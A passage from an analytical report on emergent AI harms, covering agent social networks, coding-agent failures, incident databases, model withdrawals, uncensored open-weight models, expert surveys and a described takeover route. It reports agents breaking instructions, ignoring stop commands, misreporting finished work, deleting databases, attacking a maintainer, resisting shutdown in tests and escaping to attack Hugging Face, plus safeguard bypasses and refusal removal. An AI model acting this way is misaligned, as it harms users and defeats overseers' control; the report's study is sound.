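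People also seem to have been behind many of the sensational posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to identify which agents people were influencing from the timing of their posts. An agent that runs on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals unless its owner keeps stepping in. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by the average gap. Three gaps of four hours give 0, while gaps of one, one and ten hours give more than 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people.

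Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group and 54.8% into the human-influenced group. Li traced six themes that had attracted wide attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. One theme, agents' habit of writing about "my human", came from suggestions in the site's instructions. Four accounts, apparently working together, produced about a third of the comments Li had collected up to February 5.

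This method is rough because Li had no agents whose true status was known, and an agent that decides each time whether to post will post irregularly even without human prompting. Li's main check relies on a 44-hour shutdown of the site, but the paper gives start and end times about 68 hours apart. The paper is also inconsistent about whether human-influenced or autonomous agents came back first. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) takes the more cautious view that public posts alone cannot show how much people were prompting the agents. The sensational posts are therefore poor evidence of emergent behaviour, even if people did not write all of them.

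The agents' everyday behaviour was less dramatic. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) collected 232,000 posts from the first 12 days. Two-thirds were neutral in tone, and anger was the main emotion in only 63 posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents hardly adapted to one another, however much they interacted. In the experiment by Ashery and colleagues, agents did settle on a shared letter, but they earned points for matching, and Moltbook offered no such reward.

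Agents did, however, publish passwords, access keys and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets on pages that anyone could read. They also often wrote instructions. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found commands or similar wording in 18.4% of the 39,026 posts it searched. This figure does not show how often others acted on the instructions.

Moltbook's posts could have a longer-lasting effect if developers train later models on them. When Brach and colleagues fine-tuned a small open-weight model on the posts, its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 37% to as low as 19%. The score also fell to about 21% when they used the same number of posts from Reddit, where people write most of the text, so the drop is not clear evidence of a new danger from text written by agents.

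One OpenClaw agent did harm a particular person. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a popular Python charting library, rejected code submitted by an agent called MJ Rathbun, which then published an article attacking him. The Decoder reports that the agent's anonymous owner later called the project a "social experiment" and denied having ordered the article or read it before publication, but nobody has confirmed the owner's account. Shambaugh writes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the owner had used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The owner could have switched the agent off at any time, but left it running for six days after the attack.

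### Agents at work

The best figures on agents in everyday use come from programmers, who were among the first to adopt them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on real projects, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes and misreported its own work in 23%, for example by saying it had finished a task when it hadn't.

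In about nine in ten episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 1,361 episodes caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11, or about one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of the 11, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it.

The figure of 11 hard-to-reverse cases is uncertain. An AI model judged how serious each episode was, and it agreed with human experts on only 64% of a sample. If just 1% of the 1,361 cases it labelled easily reversed were actually hard to reverse, the true number would be about 25. The study also covered only developers who had chosen to publish their records, and it could count a mistake only if the developer noticed and complained, so it leaves out the hidden mistakes that matter most for emergent risk.

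The low rate of serious damage also depended on people paying attention. In cases where the records showed how a problem ended, the agent corrected itself unprompted only 3% of the time. Objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share concerned agents breaking instructions or making false reports.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. About 0.8% of the actions, or 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These actions could have caused harm, but most were presumably what the customer wanted. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of all actions, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking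 the underlying records.

Surveys of companies produce much more alarming numbers. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA. The survey counts companies rather than actions, so its result is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. A company has a 65% chance of seeing an agent overstep at least once if it gives its agents 105,000 tasks and they overstep in one out of 100,000, or if it gives them about 105 tasks and they overstep in one out of 100.

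The rare failures can be severe. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) cites an agent from the software company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025. In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the main database of a company called PocketOS and a backup stored in the same place. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

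*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examined 30 public episodes involving coding agents and found that even experienced developers could mistake an instruction for an enforced limit. An agent told to leave a database alone may still delete it unless the developer has withheld the password. The study was too small to measure how often this happens.

### What incident databases count

Many such cases are recorded in one of two public collections. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and its editors group reports about the same alleged harm or near miss under one number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor. The monitor collects news articles automatically and uses AI to summarise them and to separate incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it could have.

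The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident records can disagree about what happened. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her inbox and told it to ask before acting. The agent lost that instruction when its software condensed a long conversation to save space. It did not stop when she told it to, and she had to shut it down at the computer it ran on. The database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent tried to delete her emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds.

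Some entries do not describe harm from a publicly released system. The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports a research finding that desktop agents often take harmful actions, but the monitor's automated explanation describes it as an event that caused harm. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* covers Anthropic's test incidents, which harmed real companies but did not involve a public product. Anyone counting harms from released systems therefore has to read each entry.

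Totals can also rise without a product becoming more dangerous to each user, because more people use it or journalists report more of the harm. ChatGPT's weekly users increased from 500 million in April 2025 to 1.2 billion in late 2026. If the rate of harm per user had stayed the same, the number of harmful events would have grown 2.4-fold. If journalists had also become twice as likely to report each event, the number of entries would have grown almost fivefold.

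News outlets also favour accidents that make a good story. An agent that got out of control in the inbox of an expert on controlling AI was bound to attract attention, while the same accident in a dentist's office might not have. Delays in recording incidents also distort recent totals. The AI Incident Database created its entry on Yue's inbox almost four months after the event.

Smaller collections can be more careful, but they are also incomplete. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests and 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept quiet about.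 The list also can't be used to work out how often such incidents happen, and companies that publish more about their models' failures will appear in it more often.

None of these collections shows how many incidents were at once surprising, widespread and irreversible. The OECD's entry on Anthropic, for example, lists the industry and the type of harm, but not how many people were affected before anyone noticed or whether the damage could be repaired. The table applies the three claims to the main cases above.

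| Case | Surprise | Spread before correction | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Tests missed it, though some testers had doubts | Probably more than 100 million people | Any decisions users had made on its advice |
| Grok's posts | The fault was in instructions outside the model | Unknown, but the posts were public | Screenshots, and the distress the posts caused |
| Flash crash | No single program was faulty | The whole US share market | Losses on trades that the exchanges let stand |
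| MJ Rathbun's article | The owner denies having ordered it | One victim, many readers | Damage to a reputation, partly repaired by his reply |
| PocketOS database | The agent went beyond its task | One company and its customers | Lost data, unless another copy existed |

None of these cases clearly fits all three claims. The GPT-4o update comes closest, but whether it qualifies depends on harm to individual users that nobody has measured. If one in a million of the 140 million people in the earlier estimate made an irreversible decision, such as giving up a necessary medicine, that would be 140 people.

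The lack of a clear case is only moderately reassuring, because people notice sudden, obvious faults first, and those are also the easiest to correct early. A harm that built up slowly across millions of conversations could go on for years without producing an incident to record.

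## Attempts to withdraw or restrict released models

When a released model proves harmful, the obvious remedy is to withdraw it. Companies have tried to withdraw hosted, leaked and openly released models, and governments have tried to keep certain models away from certain people. Providers have switched off hosted models quickly but have sometimes struggled to keep them offline, and open-weight models have stayed in circulation despite these attempts.

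### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest test of restricting a hosted model came in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against hacking. On June 12, the company received a US government order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either one, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

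Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The programmer Simon Willison timed the cut-off with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m. A minute later, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, the model was unavailable. Users saw an error message with instructions to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

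The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find security flaws in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have mostly the company's account to go on.

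Users went back to the models they had used the week before. For developers, The Next Web reported, these were GPT-5.5 or older Claude models, which were significantly worse for programming. Security specialists led by Alex Stamos complained in an open letter, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Mythos 5 became available again to some US organisations on June 26, and Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, after about 18 days.

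Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stopped harmless programming requests more often, and these went to Opus 4.8 instead. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users complained that the model now refused basic questions about biology.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that a provider can remove a leading model worldwide in an evening, but this was an easy case because the model had been on sale for only three days. Anthropic called it a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which describes how many could use it rather than how many did. Businesses that were trying it out still had their old arrangements. An insurer that had dismissed its claims clerks two years earlier would have had no such fallback. The withdrawal also did nothing about code that people had already written with the model,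 or flaws they had already found.

The evidence behind the order was thin and disputed, as evidence of emergent harms often will be when someone first notices them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's warning that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A government can avoid that problem by waiting for better evidence, but by then more people will depend on the model.

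### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI had more trouble withdrawing a model that people were used to. GPT-4o had been the default in ChatGPT for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*) when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Consumers had no transition period (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*), and their old conversations opened in the new model.

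OpenAI reversed its decision barely a day after removing GPT-4o. By noon on August 8, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back for subscribers, and by August 12 all paying users had it again. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him as saying that suddenly removing models people relied on for work "was a mistake".

Many protesters wrote about their attachment to GPT-4o rather than their work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X from the nine days around the change. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks, and 27% expressed a personal attachment to it. One poster had used it as a partner in a creative business, and others called it a friend or a safe haven. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected similar comments in Japanese, including one from a user who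 had cried all morning.

OpenAI had already admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. People's attachment to the model was therefore both a possible harm and the reason it was hard to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, some harms can make a model harder to withdraw, even when the provider is technically able to shut it down.

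It is unclear how common this is. The posts in Lai's study all used a protest hashtag and came from only 381 accounts, and people exaggerate on social media. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. A few hundred vocal customers may have been enough to change OpenAI's mind, or the company may have seen subscription cancellations that it did not disclose.

OpenAI then limited the model without removing it. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, whichever model the user had picked. The switching annoyed the same people, but it targeted the conversations in which attachment seemed most dangerous.

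On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. If it refers to the 900 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in February, it equals 900,000 people, and users who didn't pay had no ordinary way to choose GPT-4o. Protests continued, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts under the hashtag between August and March. This time the company went through with the removal, though the backlash had delayed it by 190 days.

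Two dated versions of GPT-4o are still available to software developers. OpenAI plans to shut them down on January 14, 2027, about 17 months after it first removed the model from ChatGPT. The company normally promises developers months of warning, but reserves the right to move faster for safety reasons. The long timetable shows how slowly a company retires a popular model when it has a choice. Because OpenAI never treated GPT-4o as an emergency, the timetable gives little evidence of how fast the company could act if it had to.

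### Leaked and deleted models

Meta had no way to disable copies of LLaMA after the model's weights leaked in 2023. The company sent takedown requests to websites that hosted or linked to the weights, but people were already sharing the weights directly between computers. Within days of the leak, a programmer had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

Critics feared a wave of fraud and spam. Nobody seems to have traced a major harm to the leaked copies of the first Llama model, but doing so would be hard because Meta could not see how people used them. In July 2023 the company released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so recovering the first would then have achieved little.

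In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 included images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that, where feasible, websites stop distributing versions of the model without safeguards. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted the model from its Hugging Face page without explaining why. Other users who already had the files reposted them. Hobbyists had also built thousands of variants by then, and the deletion did not affect them.

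### Altered copies and lost safeguards

Developers usually train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals through further training or by altering the parts of the model that produce them. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models modified in this way between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 modified models and 8,164 compressed versions of them that run on ordinary computers.

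Altering a model this way used to require some knowledge of its internals. In late 2025 a free program made it possible with a single command, and the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to 338. Other people then copy and repackage these models without visibly coordinating with the people who made them.

10a Labs concludes that removing an original hardly reduces its availability, because copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. A partial test came after the count, when an account that had published 936 of the compressed versions, 11% of the total, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. The study says that copies persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many of the 936 it found. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed versions, so pressure on a few accounts could make altered models harder to find, though it could not remove those that people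 have already downloaded.

An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), used a different method and found 11,598 altered models. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, about 179 million in total, and one popular model had more than 2.5 million. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because one program may download the same model every time it starts. Hugging Face had labelled only 16.5% of the altered models as not suitable for all audiences, and this label does not prevent downloads.

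None of these figures measures harm. An AI model sorted 10a Labs's findings, and no person checked its accuracy. About 41% of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest open-weight models, so many of them will comply with requests for malicious software but write it badly. Some still refuse unsafe requests; in another survey cited by 10a Labs, altered models complied with 74% of them. Of 1,643 programs built on such models, 10a Labs classed 25% as openly malicious. The rest had uses that might be harmless, such as chatting or processing documents.

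Most people who alter a model have ordinary reasons, such as teaching it a new language or making it smaller, but the altered models are still difficult to trace. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads from Hugging Face went to models at least two rounds of alteration away from the original. If the original developer announced a fault, people using those models might not realise that it could affect them.

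### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Safeguards are easier to remove than to add because they usually train a model to refuse without removing its dangerous knowledge. Some researchers have therefore tried to build models that never learn that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data, then tested whether hostile fine-tuning could restore the knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, about as much text as 5,000 short novels. That was more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand.

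A determined attacker could continue training the model, since a few thousand more steps would cost very little. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the main obstacle is getting good training text on the forbidden subject, which might take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. That would stop a casual attacker but not a government. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example through a search tool.

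Filtering can be combined with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and periodically adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used medical research as a harmless stand-in. To bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Stronger suppression makes the model somewhat worse at other things, but this trade-off improved in larger models. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many parameters, so it is too early to know whether the method will work on them.

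Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising answer to the copying problem, because it takes effect before any copies exist. It is much less useful for emergent risk. A developer can leave out virology only if they know before training that virology is the problem, and there is no distinct set of texts to remove if the fault is a tendency to flatter people or to cheat when a task looks impossible.

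### Italy's blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

A government can try to keep a model out of its own country even if it cannot withdraw it everywhere. Italy's data protection authority did this at the end of March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. Its reasons included a recent data leak and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on April 28, after adding age checks, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

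The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the block's effect using data on more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used more tools that hide their location. The block got concessions from the company, but it probably kept determined users away for only a few days.

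Italy's data protection authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, after DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores. People who already had the app could reportedly keep using it, and good figures on how many stopped are hard to find.

DeepSeek had also released the weights of its R1 model, and the Italian order did not affect copies of them. Within days of R1's release, Microsoft was offering the model on its own computers. Such copies did little to undermine the order's purpose, because the authority was worried about personal data going to China, and a copy running on an Italian company's own machine sends no data there. If the authority had been worried about something dangerous that R1 could do, the copies would have made the order nearly pointless.

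### Distillation

Keeping a hosted model's weights secret does not fully protect it, because a rival can use distillation to train a weaker model on the hosted model's answers. The rival can copy only the behavior that its questions elicit. Alpaca, a low-cost imitation of ChatGPT from 2023, learned from 52,000 examples written by a different OpenAI model.

That number is small compared with what a busy customer can collect. A hundred accounts each asking one question a minute would gather 432,000 answers in three days, the length of time Fable 5 was first available. Withdrawing a model stops the collection but doesn't recover the answers already gathered. A copy trained on those answers may also inherit any hidden fault in the model, as in the experiments where a preference for owls or a tendency to misbehave passed from a teacher model to its student.

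How much ability a weaker model gains from training on a stronger model's answers depends on the questions and on the weaker model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. People who read the copies' answers at first thought them about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but had hardly improved at tasks their training examples did not cover. DeepSeek later got better results, using about 800,000 examples, most written by its R1 model, to make much smaller models good at mathematics.

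OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of copying their models in this way. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

It is hard to tell how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. American companies have a reason to exaggerate its importance, Chinese companies have a reason to play it down, and the training data that could settle the question is secret. Researchers could partly test its effect by checking whether Chinese models fall further behind after American companies make distillation harder, but chips, staff and research methods would be changing at the same time.

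Even a small benefit from distillation would matter for containment. If it saves a rival a few months of work, a withdrawn model's abilities will reappear elsewhere a few months sooner.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who had the power to act | Time taken | What they recovered | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government by order, Anthropic in practice | Under 5 hours | All customers' access, for at least two weeks | Work already done, and similar abilities in other models |
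| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 1 day at first, then 190 more to remove it from ChatGPT | Access through ChatGPT | Versions for developers until January 2027 |
| LLaMA | Meta, by request only | Never completed | Some public links | Private copies |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway, over its own page | Immediate for that page | The official download | Reposted copies and thousands of variants |
| ChatGPT in Italy | The data protection authority and OpenAI | About a day to block, four weeks to settle | New privacy controls | Access for people who hid their location |
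| DeepSeek in Italy | The authority and the app stores | A few days | Downloads of the official app | Installed apps and all copies of the weights |
| Distillation | The provider, by closing accounts | Depends on detection | Future answers | Answers already collected, and models trained on them |

No one in these cases withdrew a model because of a severe harm that was already spreading. The US order concerned a possible misuse, OpenAI mostly wanted to simplify its product, and Italy was protecting personal data. The cases are good evidence of what the people in charge were able to do, but weaker evidence of what they would do in an emergency, when customers might be more willing to accept losing a model.

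### Open release and limits further downstream

The permanence of open-weight models is also one of their benefits. Businesses built on downloaded models lost nothing on June 12, 2026. If OpenAI had released GPT-4o's weights, people who liked the model could have kept using it indefinitely. A hospital may reasonably prefer a model that neither a supplier nor a foreign government can take away.

Open weights also help people find emergent faults. The researchers who traced misconduct to features inside models, and those who found that hidden traits often failed to pass from one model to another, mostly worked on Llama, Qwen and other open-weight models. They could not have done the same work on GPT-4.1, because OpenAI keeps its internals private.

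If copies can't be recalled, the alternative is to limit the harm later. Kapoor and Narayanan favor strengthening the likely targets, such as hospitals' software. The precedent for controlling the models themselves is also discouraging. Kahn reports that a security researcher pointed out that American attempts to restrict the export of encryption software in the 1990s generally failed.

Some restrictions apply to what people make with a model. The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, gives online platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent. The law covers AI-generated images, whether they came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 or from a model that nobody has tried to withdraw. It cannot stop someone from making such an image or sending it privately to the victim's family.

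Other limits make altered models less convenient to obtain. 10a Labs found that the number of programs built on altered models grew fastest when those models became easy to install, well before the number of models surged. Many people evidently use whatever is simplest, so a site that stops offering altered models by default could reduce casual misuse even if every copy survived. It would make little difference to a professional criminal, who needs to find a copy only once.

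These measures all depend on knowing roughly what the harm looks like. A platform can remove a fake photograph when the woman in it complains. If thousands of companies were running copies of a model that marked down job applicants with foreign names, no applicant would know to complain, and the developer would have no list of companies to warn.

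## Expert surveys, scientific panels and insider testimony

Nobody has yet documented a harm from AI that was clearly unexpected, widespread and irreversible, so estimates of how likely such a harm is depend partly on judgement. Researchers have surveyed experts, two international panels have reviewed the evidence, and people with inside knowledge of AI companies have described what worries them.

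### The MIT survey of 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 people in 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do by September 2030. The team, mainly from MIT and the University of Queensland, accepted people with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine said they worked at a leading AI company.

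The researchers used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then change their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. This procedure clears up misunderstandings and keeps people from deferring to famous colleagues, though some may still move towards the majority view.

Participants rated only the risks they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global loss of privacy. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

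| Risk | People with relevant knowledge | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
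| Races between companies or countries | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the average answer was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five risks, including environmental harm and inequality, stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

"Catastrophe" covers a wider range of events here than most readers would expect. A loss of $84 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would pass the $100 billion mark even if nobody died. The definition therefore suits small harms repeated many times, but the percentages are not probabilities of mass death.

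The percentages also cannot be combined into an overall probability of catastrophe, because the categories overlap. A virus designed with AI, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. If 18 separate risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%, but only if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure.

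Participants also understood the questions differently. One counted deaths from AI-assisted drones in Ukraine as harm that dangerous capabilities had already caused. Another asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only harm that would not have happened without it. The researchers deliberately kept their description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so one participant may have imagined a few voluntary tests while another imagined strict new laws.

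The sample probably leans towards people who are worried about AI. People often specialise in a risk because it alarms them, and someone who thinks AI risk is exaggerated has little reason to spend three rounds rating it. The team invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 took part. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks.

Saeri and colleagues are mostly careful about what their figures show, describing them as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". MIT's web summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less careful. One of its headlines states that 18 risk areas "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", as if this were a measured probability. The summary also argues that such a probability would be intolerable under most established risk management frameworks. That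 is a fair reason to examine the risks more closely, but frameworks for dams, for example, can draw on records of past failures, while these AI estimates rest on expert belief.

The survey had no questions about whether a harm would go undetected in testing, spread before anyone noticed or be irreversible, but some of the written comments are more relevant to these issues than the numerical results are. One participant feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents whose combined behaviour nobody had foreseen, and that people would then be unable to "just turn it off". Another expected many narrow agents to cause smaller failures, and thought this more likely within five years than a disaster caused by a single superintelligence.

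### Lower estimates and inconsistent answers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, produced much lower figures. Its participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2030. The typical AI specialist put it at 0.35% and the typical superforecaster at 0.01%.

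These figures are compatible with the MIT survey, because 800 million deaths is a far higher threshold than one million deaths or $100 billion. The gap within the tournament is more telling, because two well-informed groups answered the same question and differed 35-fold. Months of discussion did little to bring their views on AI closer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme events than superforecasters do. They also report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but that margin would allow one estimate to be 20% and the other 2%.

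In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, estimates of the risk from AI depended on how the question was worded. When asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median respondent said 5%. Other respondents were asked how likely the same outcome was to happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

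### Two panels on loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and a new United Nations panel both considered loss of control. Neither put its own probability on it.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause such a scenario but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. They also warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release, because models had become better at recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them.

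The series has recorded disagreement about loss of control from the start. Computer Weekly reported that the interim edition set out differing opinions on how likely it was. According to the full 2025 edition, some experts found it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

The UN General Assembly set up its own panel in 2025, with 40 members from every region of the world. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, has a more urgent tone. The panel warned that the risk of losing control of agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. It found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and pointed to laboratory tests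 in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The two conclusions are compatible. Bengio's team judged what systems could do at the time, while the UN panel described a trend and the lack of a dependable remedy. Systems without reliable safeguards may not be dangerous while their capabilities are very limited, but those limits are a poor reason to make them more capable.

The UN panel is supposed to document disagreements as well as consensus. Its report does this for the economy, with forecasts that range from a small gain in productivity to a tenfold rise in output, but gives only one view on loss of control. A disclaimer explains that the report reflects a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point, but readers can't tell how many members objected to the loss-of-control warning. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report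 Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticises the report for obscuring disagreement, which it argues is to be expected among 40 experts and worth showing.

The panel's co-chairs went further in public. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. He is right that no such guarantee exists, but this is not an estimate of the danger. The journalist Maria Ressa called the risks to societies, security and "our species" too high.

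Agreement between these groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because their membership overlaps. Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UN panel cites repeatedly, and two other members of the panel were senior advisers to the report. At least six people who helped write the report also co-wrote the MIT survey. People who read the same papers and work on the same projects can make the same mistake. However, Kapoor, who helped write Bengio's report, and Narayanan, one of its senior advisers, both expect AI to change society slowly, so the overlap is not limited to one side of the debate.

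All three groups also finished their work before OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Their conclusions were therefore not reactions to that summer's incidents, and some members may have changed their minds since.

### Ajeya Cotra's assessment

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, published a personal assessment in August 2026, in the same week as the investigators' findings. It listed five things Cotra had got wrong beforehand. The investigation showed that Cotra was wrong to expect a few agents escaping separately, perhaps leaving one another an occasional note, and wrong to assume that they were trying to get the answers to their tasks.

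This list is better evidence of surprise than any survey answer. Cotra studies this kind of risk for a living, knew from OpenAI's first announcement that several models were involved, and still badly underestimated what had happened. But Cotra wrote the list afterwards, and people tend to misremember their earlier expectations.

The assessment became known for a different passage. Compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, Cotra wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The route Cotra had in mind starts inside an AI company:

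1. Agents set up a hidden operation on the company's computers.
2. They bring newer, more capable models into it and weaken the systems that might detect it.
3. The company hands more and more of its work to those models, until the agents control how it develops AI.
4. Governments and armed forces have by then come to depend on the same models, so the agents can seize power.

Cotra expected the most advanced agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, by the end of February 2027. Her forecast was only about what agents would be capable of, though some readers took it as a prediction that a takeover would happen by then.

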